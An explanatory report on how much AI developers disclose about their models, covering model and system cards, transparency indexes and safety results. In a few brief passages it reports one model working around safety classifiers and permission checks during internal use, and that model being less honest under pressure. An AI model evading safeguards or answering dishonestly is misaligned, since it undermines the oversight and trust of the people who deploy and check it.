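# What AI developers disclose about deployed models and research models

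## Models, systems and the documents that describe them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build these models, sell access to some, and keep others for research or for their own staff. They also publish documents about the models, from scientific papers to launch announcements, but how much outsiders can learn from them varies greatly. A developer may publish the exact number of parameters (the numerical values a model acquires in training) and a table of the training data for one model. It may omit both for another model that millions of people use, yet publish two hundred pages of test results for it.

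The word "model" adds to the difficulty because it can mean the trained network, one saved version of that network, or the whole product through which customers use it.

### How a trained model becomes a product

Development runs from data collection to monitoring after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the stages often overlap and that different companies sometimes carry out different ones. Engineers and data workers first gather text, largely from the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful or private material. The model then goes through pre-training, the first large training run. It predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in document after document, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the correct token more likely.

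Engineers call the result a base model. It will continue almost any text in the same style, so it makes a poor assistant and may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it shapes how the model answers and acts. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Post-training can substantially change how a model responds without raising its exam scores. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model and the post-trained model did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions, although post-training had made the model more factually accurate and more likely to behave as OpenAI wanted. Developers have since used post-training for harder skills too, such as working through a mathematical problem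 in many steps.

During training, developers save copies of the model's parameters at intervals, called checkpoints or "snapshots", and pick one to release. Testers may work with several. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, most results come from the final snapshots, but Anthropic also made a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. A product name can refer to different checkpoints over time. When OpenAI updated two products in October 2026, it kept their names and published a separate safety document for the update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

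A checkpoint is a large file of numbers. To turn it into a product, the developer adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat site, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. A programmer who uses the same model without that prompt may therefore see somewhat different behaviour.

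Developers also add safeguards, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Many developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy "defence-in-depth". A safeguard can also change which model replies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, at the June 2026 launch, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered queries on some sensitive topics in place of Fable 5. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

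A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a fixed procedure. A coding agent, for example, is a model inside a scaffold that lets it open files, run programs and try again after an error. The product's settings also determine test-time compute, which is the computation used to produce answers rather than to train the model. More test-time compute often helps with hard problems but costs more.

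Finally, the developer has to serve the model, which means running it on enough hardware to answer many people at once. Quantization reduces the cost by storing the model's numbers at lower precision. A model with 175 billion parameters takes up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 88 gigabytes at 4 bits. The quantized model's parameters differ slightly from the original's, and depending on the method, its answers may be slightly worse. Developers can also charge more for speed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a "fast mode" that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

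The model together with all these additions is a system. The distinction between model and system matters most in an evaluation, which is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Changing the prompt, the scaffold or the test-time compute may change the score, even though the parameters stay the same. A benchmark is a fixed, shared evaluation that lets different developers report scores on the same questions.

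### Production, research, internal and open-weight models

A production model is one that customers or the public can use through an app, an API, or both. A research model is one that people build or use mainly to produce findings. An internal model is one that its developer uses but has not released. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, even if the training data and code stay secret.

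These labels describe access and purpose, so a model can carry two of them at once or move from one to another. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a research paper in May 2020 and began offering commercial access to it within weeks. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities, and opened it to the public on July 9, 2026. Other companies can also modify and republish an open-weight model. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of R1, the search company Perplexity gave the model further post-training and published the result as R1 1776.

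One set of weights can belong to two access groups. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, but anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos to vetted people and organisations. In the system card's summary, Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards", but ten pages later it says the model has "no safeguards".

Internal models are the hardest to learn about from outside, though the documents for a later release sometimes include some information about the period before it. Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1 and reported that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 also has a section on internal deployment, which appears in the contents of *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026).

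### The documents and their readers

Most public information about a model comes from seven kinds of document.

| Document | Who writes it | Main readers | Usual contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | The researchers who did the work | Other researchers | Methods, experiments and results, ideally in enough detail to repeat them |
| Technical report | The developer, often with the company as named author | Researchers, expert customers | A paper's form, with as much detail as the developer chooses |
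| Model card | The model's developer | People choosing a model or building on it | Intended uses, test results, limits |
| System card | The developer, with contributions from outside testers | Researchers, officials, journalists, customers | A model card's matter, plus safeguards and risk tests for the deployed product |
| Launch post | The developer | Customers, the public | Best scores, examples, price, availability |
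| Press release | The company's communications staff | Journalists, investors | A short announcement with quotations |
| Programmers' documentation | The developer's engineers and technical writers | Programmers | Version names, settings, input limits, prices |

The difference in purpose shows when two documents cover the same release. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), begins with "the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work" and soon turns to a price cut estimated at 25% for typical workloads. The system card's summary also reports strong scores, but it adds that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models".

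The title of a release document is a poor guide to its contents. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction on February 6 from "model card" to "system card", but an entry four days later refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". Google DeepMind described Gemini 3 Pro in a short model card, a separate report on severe risks and a supplement on methods, while Meta called its document for Muse Spark a "Safety & Preparedness Report". Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared these and five other release documents and interpreted the system card as a public justification for releasing the product as well as a description of it. Meta's report is structured as such a justification. Meta first judged that Muse Spark, without safeguards, had probably reached its high-risk category in chemistry and biology. It then described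 several layers of protection and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable for use in its Meta AI product. That conclusion depends on those protections and would not carry over to the model alone.

The volume of documentation has become a problem in itself. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, counted roughly 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards, with the system cards averaging about 30,700. Some cards consist mostly of capability scores and others mostly of safety tests, so readers find few direct comparisons. Newer kinds of document add to the volume, including a standardised summary of training data. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) named its web crawler and gave the dates of data collection.

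### From the model card to the system card

Model cards were originally much shorter. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed that a record of one or two pages should accompany every released model. They had in mind tools such as face detectors, which had turned out to fail more often on darker-skinned women. Their card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They mainly wanted developers to break results down by group, for instance by age and gender together, since a good average can hide a bad result for some people.

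The proposal gave developers considerable discretion over what to disclose. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the card should not oblige a company to "reveal proprietary training techniques", and that full detail on training data might be impossible to give. The card for one of their two worked examples, a classifier for abusive comments, lists the training data as proprietary. They acknowledged as a weakness that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and therefore wanted outside audits as well.

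Model cards spread widely, helped by Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models, but they follow the original proposal unevenly. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined ten cards alongside earlier studies and a set of ethics guidelines. All ten cards covered the quality of data, training process or results in some way, but descriptions of the factors that affect accuracy were scarce, even though the original template gives those factors their own section. The sample is small, and five of the cards came from a pool that earlier studies had praised, which would, if anything, make the results look better than is typical.

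Research papers were meanwhile giving far more technical detail than a model card asks for. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and gave its size as 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. They named the hardware (Nvidia V100 processors in a cluster that Microsoft provided) and printed the training mixture as a table:

| Dataset | Tokens available | Share of training mix |
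|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered web pages | 410 billion | 60% |
| WebText2, pages collected through links | 19 billion | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

Outsiders could use these numbers to estimate how much computation GPT-3's training took. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, and a common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ operations. The table also shows that OpenAI favoured sources it considered better, since the model went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but saw less than half of the Common Crawl text. However, Brown and colleagues described Books1 and Books2 only as "two internet-based books corpora", so nobody outside OpenAI could check the source of about a sixth of the training mix.

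OpenAI broke with earlier practice in March 2023, when it published its technical report on GPT-4. Citing competition and safety, it gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", or about how it had built the dataset and trained the model. The report described GPT-4 only briefly, as a Transformer (the standard design for language models) that had learned from public and licensed data and whose post-training included human feedback. OpenAI did include a graph showing that it had predicted GPT-4's final prediction error from much smaller training runs, but it scaled the computation axis so that GPT-4 equals 1. Readers can see how many times larger GPT-4's run was than the others, but they can't work out the absolute size of any run.

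Fortune (2023) quoted a complaint that the 98-page paper disclosed "nothing" about the contents of the training set. This is a slight overstatement, because the paper named two broad categories of data, but nobody could rebuild or audit a dataset from them. Although OpenAI cut back on details of how it had built the model, it expanded its account of possible harms in a long system card attached to the paper. The card described risks and tests by outside experts, and Samadi credits it with helping to establish the genre.

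Later documents have kept to that pattern. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the training data in one sentence, which lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers, but gives no proportions. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, but it has one main paragraph on the sources of the training data, and its table of contents lists no section on architecture or size. Readers in 2026 can learn how often a Claude model refuses malicious coding requests, but they have to guess at its size, which OpenAI disclosed for GPT-3 in 2020 along with a rough account of its training data.

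This history leaves three questions about any current model: what its developer discloses, how the developer's claims relate to the tests behind them, and why the rest stays secret.

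## What developers publish about deployed models

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about one flagship model each. (A foundation model is a large model on which people build many different products.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40.69 across 13 companies, compared with averages of 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

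These scores come from the December 2025 edition, the newest on the website of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), though some websites date them to 2026. They cover the flagship models of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 (Stanford CRFM, 2025). All three have since had successors.

### How a company earns a point

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. Thirty concern the model itself, including its size, test results, risks and how the company released it. The last 36 concern what happens after release, including who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it handles misuse. Every indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and a sample answer.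 To earn the point for licensed data, for instance, a company must name its five largest sources by volume.

All indicators carry equal weight and allow no partial credit, so disclosing an organisation chart counts for as much as disclosing the size of the training data. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the other 138 by discussion.

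Seven companies wrote their own reports for the researchers to score. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents and also had an AI agent search the same sources. On average, the agent found additional material on 13 indicators per company and missed material the researchers had found on 8. Public information about these models is evidently so scattered that a specialist team can overlook much of it.

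All 13 companies then saw their provisional scores and could object or publish more. This raised the average score by 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. A score therefore partly reflects how much staff time a company spent on the exercise. It also measures only whether a company published something, so a developer whose model does badly on a risk test can earn the same point as one whose model does well.

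| Company | Model scored in 2025 | 2024 score | 2025 score | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 49 | 35 | Company |
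| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | Grok 3 | – | 14 | Researchers |

### What the companies disclosed

Companies earned on average 27% of the available points on resources, 46% on the model and 49% on its use. Scores varied widely within each group. On resources, IBM got all 34 points, Mistral and Midjourney got none, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic got at most three each.

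| Item | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Who provided the computing power | 9 |
| Security measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Detailed architecture | 5 |
| Outside parties hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Measured effect of the safeguards | 3 |
| Computation used in the final training run | 2 |
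| Cost of building the model | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Sources of licensed data | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

**Architecture.** Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got none of the four points for model information. To earn the point for basic properties, a company must disclose the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture together, so a developer that describes the inputs and outputs but withholds the number of parameters gets the same zero as one that discloses nothing. The other three points are for describing the architecture in detail, naming any earlier models from which the developer derived this one, and disclosing the time and computation the model needs for a specified task. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which had released their models' weights, got three points each. Anyone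 who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters.

Releasing a model's weights reveals much less about its training data than about the model itself. Eight companies got none of the five points for the properties of their data: size, mix of languages, mix of subjects, outside access, and whether an outsider could rebuild it. Only IBM described its data well enough for others to replicate it and, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), let outside parties such as auditors see it. IBM was also the only company to name its sources of licensed data, despite many news reports of other developers' deals with publishers. OpenAI earned one of the 12 points for explaining how it acquired data, although in 2020 it had published a table of GPT-3's training mixture.

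**Computation and cost.** Nine companies disclosed who provided their computing power. This has little downside for them, since several own the data centres. Only IBM and Writer, a US company that sells to businesses, disclosed the amount of computation, and only they stated a cost. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for trial runs to choose training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for post-training. Writer gave a total of $7–8 million, including about $6 million for computing.

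These models are small, with Granite 3 8B at 8 billion parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models with the highest estimated training computation disclosed the least about that computation. IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that a company can answer almost every question on the list, but weaker evidence that a company competing to build the most capable model could do so without much disadvantage.

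**Energy.** Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use of training. Meta was the only large US technology company other than IBM to publish anything. It estimated Llama 4's training emissions at 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by the "location-based" method, which uses the average emissions of the local power grid. Its estimate was zero by the "market-based" method, which credits Meta for the clean electricity it buys. Some companies instead publish a figure for an average question and answer. Calculating a total from that figure requires the number of questions people ask, which companies rarely publish.

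No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Writer still earned all five points for usage data, probably because of a scoring rule that gives a company the point if it says it doesn't have the information and names whoever does. Writer and IBM told the researchers that they lack usage data because their customers run the models. Anthropic earned three of the five points and has published analyses of a million consumer conversations and of the economic tasks people use Claude for. Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI did not explain whether a user's deletion request also removes that user's data from the training set.

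**Evaluations.** Twelve companies published capability results at release, but only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Four companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, published risk results at release. Good capability scores help sell a model, whereas Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risk results could expose a company to lawsuits. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published measurements of how well their safeguards worked. OpenAI and Anthropic did better than most on these items. Their total scores were middling, but they disclosed much more about how they test their models than about how they build them.

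The customers a company serves seem to matter more to how much it discloses than whether it releases weights. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, and the seven that also serve consumers through their own apps averaged 30. Business buyers take on some of the model's risks and have reason to ask about its data and safeguards. The five open-weight developers averaged 50, compared with 35 for the other eight, but that lead depends entirely on IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30, and their open models had far more influence in 2025.

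### How much of the decline is real

The average fell by 17 points from 2024 to 2025, but the two averages cover different companies. The researchers scored 14 companies in 2024. In 2025 they scored nine of those and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. The average for the nine returning companies fell roughly six points, from about 55 to 49. The departure of five higher-scoring companies lowered the overall average by about three more points, and the addition of the four newcomers, which averaged 21.5, lowered it by the remaining eight or nine. About half of the decline therefore comes from companies that had no earlier score and may have been just as opaque in 2024.

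Even the six-point drop is hard to interpret, because the researchers changed most of the indicators. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. Many became stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in post-training. Some indicators became easier. For example, companies now had to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. Wan and colleagues give no 2024 scores on the new list, so it is unknown how much these changes affected the scores.

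The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% (7 of 23) in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined. One company told the researchers that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

Reports matter because companies often put previously unpublished facts in them. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54 in 2025, while those that left the writing to the researchers averaged 25. Part of this gap may be a real difference in openness. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that depend on inherently public things, such as released weights or a change log, where a report should make no difference. Companies with their own reports still averaged 4.6 of the six points, against 3.5 for the others.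 But that gap is much smaller than the overall one, which suggests that writing a report itself adds a lot of points.

The same effect makes the 2024 scores look better in comparison. The researchers first asked for reports that year, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Among the six companies in all three editions, AI21 Labs gained 41 points from 2023 to 2025, Amazon 27, Anthropic 10 and Google 1, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23. The six gained about seven points on average, despite the stricter questions.

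Some of the decline is nevertheless real, because Wan and colleagues found cases in which a company had answered a question in 2024 and stopped answering it in 2025:

- AI21 Labs had given its earlier model's training computation as 6 × 10²³ operations, about twice the estimate for GPT-3, its energy use as 570,000–760,000 kilowatt-hours, and its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens. It gave none of these for Jamba. It had also put its carbon emissions at between 2 and 300 tonnes, a range so wide that its loss hardly matters.
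- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and no longer did. It had also explained, for GPT-4, how automated systems and human reviewers detect misuse and when it suspends accounts. Its system card for o3 has much less on the subject.
- Meta had listed the kinds of harmful request that Llama 2 should refuse, and made no similar disclosure for Llama 4.

A fourth case, Meta's, is less clear. Meta had said that it trained its earlier model on 16,000 Nvidia A100 processors. For Llama 4, it reported 7.38 million processor-hours on a newer type of processor, but not the number of processors. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial regression, although processor-hours are more useful for estimating the total computation. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 at least partly because it entered an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, and the closed one got no points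 on resources.

The results are better evidence of a decline at Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, whose scores fell by 29, 37 and 14 points, than of a decline across the industry. Of the other six returning companies, four lost fewer than ten points each, and IBM and Writer gained 31 and 16.

### A scorecard with a different ranking

A company's transparency score also depends on what the scorers value. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models and put xAI at around 80%, alongside Microsoft and Anthropic, while the Transparency Index gave it 14 out of 100.

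Their method differs from the index's in almost every way. A program searches the web for each item on a list and passes what it finds to three language models, which vote on whether the documentation describes the item in detail, only mentions it or omits it. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. Items about a model's tests and risks make up 45% of the total score. Detailed architecture is worth 4%, the training dataset 7% and energy use 1%, so a company can score well while disclosing little about how it built the model.

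Much of the disagreement over xAI probably comes from those weights. The models also differ. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, whereas Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the later Grok 4.1's card, which concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. The Atlas is also less reliable for judging any single company, because automated graders can give high scores to confident paragraphs that lack substance, and no researcher negotiated the scores with the developers. It has the advantage of covering only what an ordinary reader could find online.

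Its results across all the models are more useful than its ranking. The 50 models lost 74% of the points for documentation of deception (148 of 200), which means a model misleading its users or testers. They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and 58% for tests of child safety.

Mamirov and colleagues also read 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found nearly the opposite of what the large closed developers do. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics, while only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards are also hard to compare because they used 97 different headings for information about how to use a model.

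A low score can also mean that the information is in another document. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) scored the disclosures of 26 downloadable code-writing models on 20 ethical topics, from consent and licensing to wages and energy. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 for the model cards alone, and 2.82 with the papers and other documents they refer to. For example, all 26 cards left Hugging Face's carbon emissions field empty, but some of the accompanying papers give a figure.

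Including linked documents also changed the apparent trend. Xu and colleagues found 14 large regressions between releases and 7 large improvements when they looked only at the cards, but 7 regressions and 16 improvements when they included the linked documents. Their sample contains no closed flagship model, and a language model did most of the scoring, with humans checking some of its scores. Still, a newer card that is shorter than its predecessor is poor evidence of growing secrecy until someone has checked whether the missing material moved to another document.

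### Late and missing documents

Developers sometimes release a model without a technical report or system card. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, though it had published a detailed one for Llama 2. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one that advances the limits of what AI can do. Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 well after people could use the model. Stanford HAI reports that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

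The timing matters most for risk results. Customers choose a model and start building on it in its first weeks, and a safety document that is published later can't inform that choice. The Transparency Index therefore gives points for evaluations only if the developer tests before release and publishes at release. Twelve companies, including Google, met this condition for capabilities, but four met it for risks, and Google was not one of them.

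People who use or build on any widely used model need some of the information in a system card, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests or makes things up. OpenAI's reason for omitting the GPT-4.1 card doesn't account for this need. It is defensible if the purpose of a system card is to show that a more capable model hasn't crossed a danger threshold, because a card for a less capable model would add little.

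### What recent cards contain

By late 2025 the main developers were publishing some kind of card for their flagship models, with quite different contents. Mamirov and colleagues compared five of them:

| Model | What its documentation emphasises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Training data, architecture, sustainability, safety evaluations, severe risks |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Refusals, resistance to attack, dangerous uses, data and training |
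| Llama 4 (Meta) | Environmental footprint, quantization, safeguards, severe risks, fine-tuning |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Tests by outside organisations, biological and cyber risks, deception, flattery of users, system-level protections |
| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | Risks from agents, alignment, cyber tests, studies of the model's internal workings, cheating on tasks, the model's welfare |

Only the Gemini, Grok and Llama rows include how the company built the model, and a section on a topic may contain very little. Google's card for Gemini 3 has a section on architecture, but Mamirov and colleagues checked whether such sections exist and seem detailed. The Transparency Index has a stricter standard, which requires developers to disclose a model's size. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents have by far the most on testing. They are more informative than the rest for a customer worried about misuse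 or unreliable agents, but less informative for one worried about copyright or energy.

Model cards became more common in 2026, including at companies near the bottom of the index. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns them into trading cards, covers 28 models from nine developers. These include xAI's Grok 4.6, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and three Meta models from August and September 2026. Meta's safety report for Muse Spark is another sign that the company's low score for 2025 may not describe its current practice.

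The largest developers publish especially often. The Free Systems set has seven Anthropic models released between April and September 2026, and nine OpenAI models released between April 2025 and September 2026. The site lists the source for its GPT-6 Astra entry as 28,000 words long, which is about average for a system card.

Recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI also cover the companies' internal use of their models. None of the 2025 index's 100 indicators concerns a model's behaviour inside the company that built it, so what a company publishes on that subject does not affect its score.

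Developers also publish important material outside the cards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, credits Anthropic with "industry-leading transparency" for publishing its system prompts and its specifications of how its models should behave. A system prompt is more useful to some readers than a long test report because it contains the instructions behind a product's behaviour. The review also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or expanded their safety frameworks, which are company policies for handling severe risks. However, some of the frameworks lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

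### Safety results from Chinese developers

Alibaba and DeepSeek received identical scores on 88 of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators, and both got few or no points for evaluating risks. A much larger review suggests that published safety results are rare among Chinese developers generally. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

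SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). For nine of those (1.1% of all releases), the result was available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. The other 13 had some disclosure, but no result that clearly belonged to one model.

The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each (857 in total), far more than the number of flagship products any of them sells. A developer might reasonably test one model thoroughly and not repeat the work for every minor version. The percentages therefore can't be compared with the index's finding that four of 13 companies published risk results for their flagships. A fair comparison would need the same count for American and European developers, including their small and experimental models. Even so, nine results available at launch is strikingly few for almost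 six years of releases by some of the world's most widely used open-weight developers.

Companies may also have run tests without publishing them. Some Chinese test results are public, but in a form that SemiAnalysis's criterion would exclude. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, released safety evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous. Customers can learn from these results that some Chinese models have serious weaknesses, but not which models.

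Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) saw Chinese regulation as a compensating strength. They thought its binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents give Chinese firms a stronger baseline of accountability on some measures than Western companies have. Such rules can help the authorities without giving the public any test results.

Outside testers can supply some of what a developer leaves out. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Z.AI's GLM-5.2, it noted that Z.AI had reported no results on hacking benchmarks. CAISI ran its own tests and found the model similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

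## What developers publish about research models

Developers do not consistently say more about research models than about the models they sell. In August 2025 OpenAI published the exact parameter count of a model it was giving away. In October 2026 it published 722 mathematical papers by a model it had neither released nor named. How much outsiders learn depends mainly on whether they can get the weights and on whether the developer made the model for others to use, for a single experiment or for its own work.

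### Open-weight and closed models from one company

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025, and its new flagship, GPT-5, later the same week. Anyone may use the gpt-oss models commercially, so many of their users are not researchers, but they are also the models OpenAI offers to people who want to study a model's internals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has a technical section much like the GPT-3 paper of 2020. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* follows the practice, begun with GPT-4, of withholding such technical details. A newsletter article from that month, *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, lists the GPT-5 models' architecture, training methods and training data as undisclosed.

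The gpt-oss models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small component picks a few of them for each token. The model therefore has far more parameters than it uses for any one token, and OpenAI gives both numbers.

| Item | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | Not disclosed |
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | Not disclosed |
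| Parameters active for each token | 5.1 billion | Not disclosed |
| Experts per layer | 128, with 4 active for each token | Not disclosed |
| Precision of the weights | 4.25 bits for more than 90% of them | Not disclosed |
| Training time | 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors | Not disclosed |
| Training data | "Trillions of tokens" of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge | Broad categories of source |
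| End of the training data | June 2024 | September 2024 |

OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss are consistent with each other. The experts hold 114.71 billion of the parameters, and each token uses 4 of every 128 experts, or about 3.58 billion of those parameters. Attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, adds 0.96 billion, and the step that turns the result back into words adds about 0.58 billion. The total is 5.12 billion active parameters, close to the 5.13 billion in OpenAI's detailed table. With the experts stored at 4.25 bits per parameter and everything else at 16 bits, the file should take up about 65.2 gigabytes, and OpenAI's figure converts to 65.3.

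Readers can also roughly estimate the computation used in training. An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If OpenAI's processors averaged 20–40% of that speed, training took between 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about five to ten times as many as GPT-3's training. GPT-5's system card doesn't give enough information to do the same calculation.

Most of what OpenAI disclosed concerns the architecture, which the weights would have revealed anyway. It also disclosed the training time, which nobody can work out from the weights alone. But it withheld much of what the weights don't reveal, including the names of the datasets, the proportions in which it mixed them and the exact number of tokens. It describes the post-training data only as a wide range of problems "from coding, math, science, and more". The two documents therefore differ much less on data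 than on architecture.

The gpt-oss card also contains a little information about OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI says it post-trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it used for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous material from the pre-training data. These details hint at methods the company applies to several products, but they don't justify guesses about architecture. For example, the 128 experts in gpt-oss-120b are not evidence of how many experts GPT-5 has, or whether it has any.

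GPT-5 is also harder to describe because the name covers several models. A table in the system card lists six, from gpt-5-main, the successor to GPT-4o, to gpt-5-thinking-pro. OpenAI focuses on two of them. In ChatGPT, a router sends each conversation to a faster model or to one that reasons for longer. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, argues that this presentation "deliberately makes the definition of model unclear".

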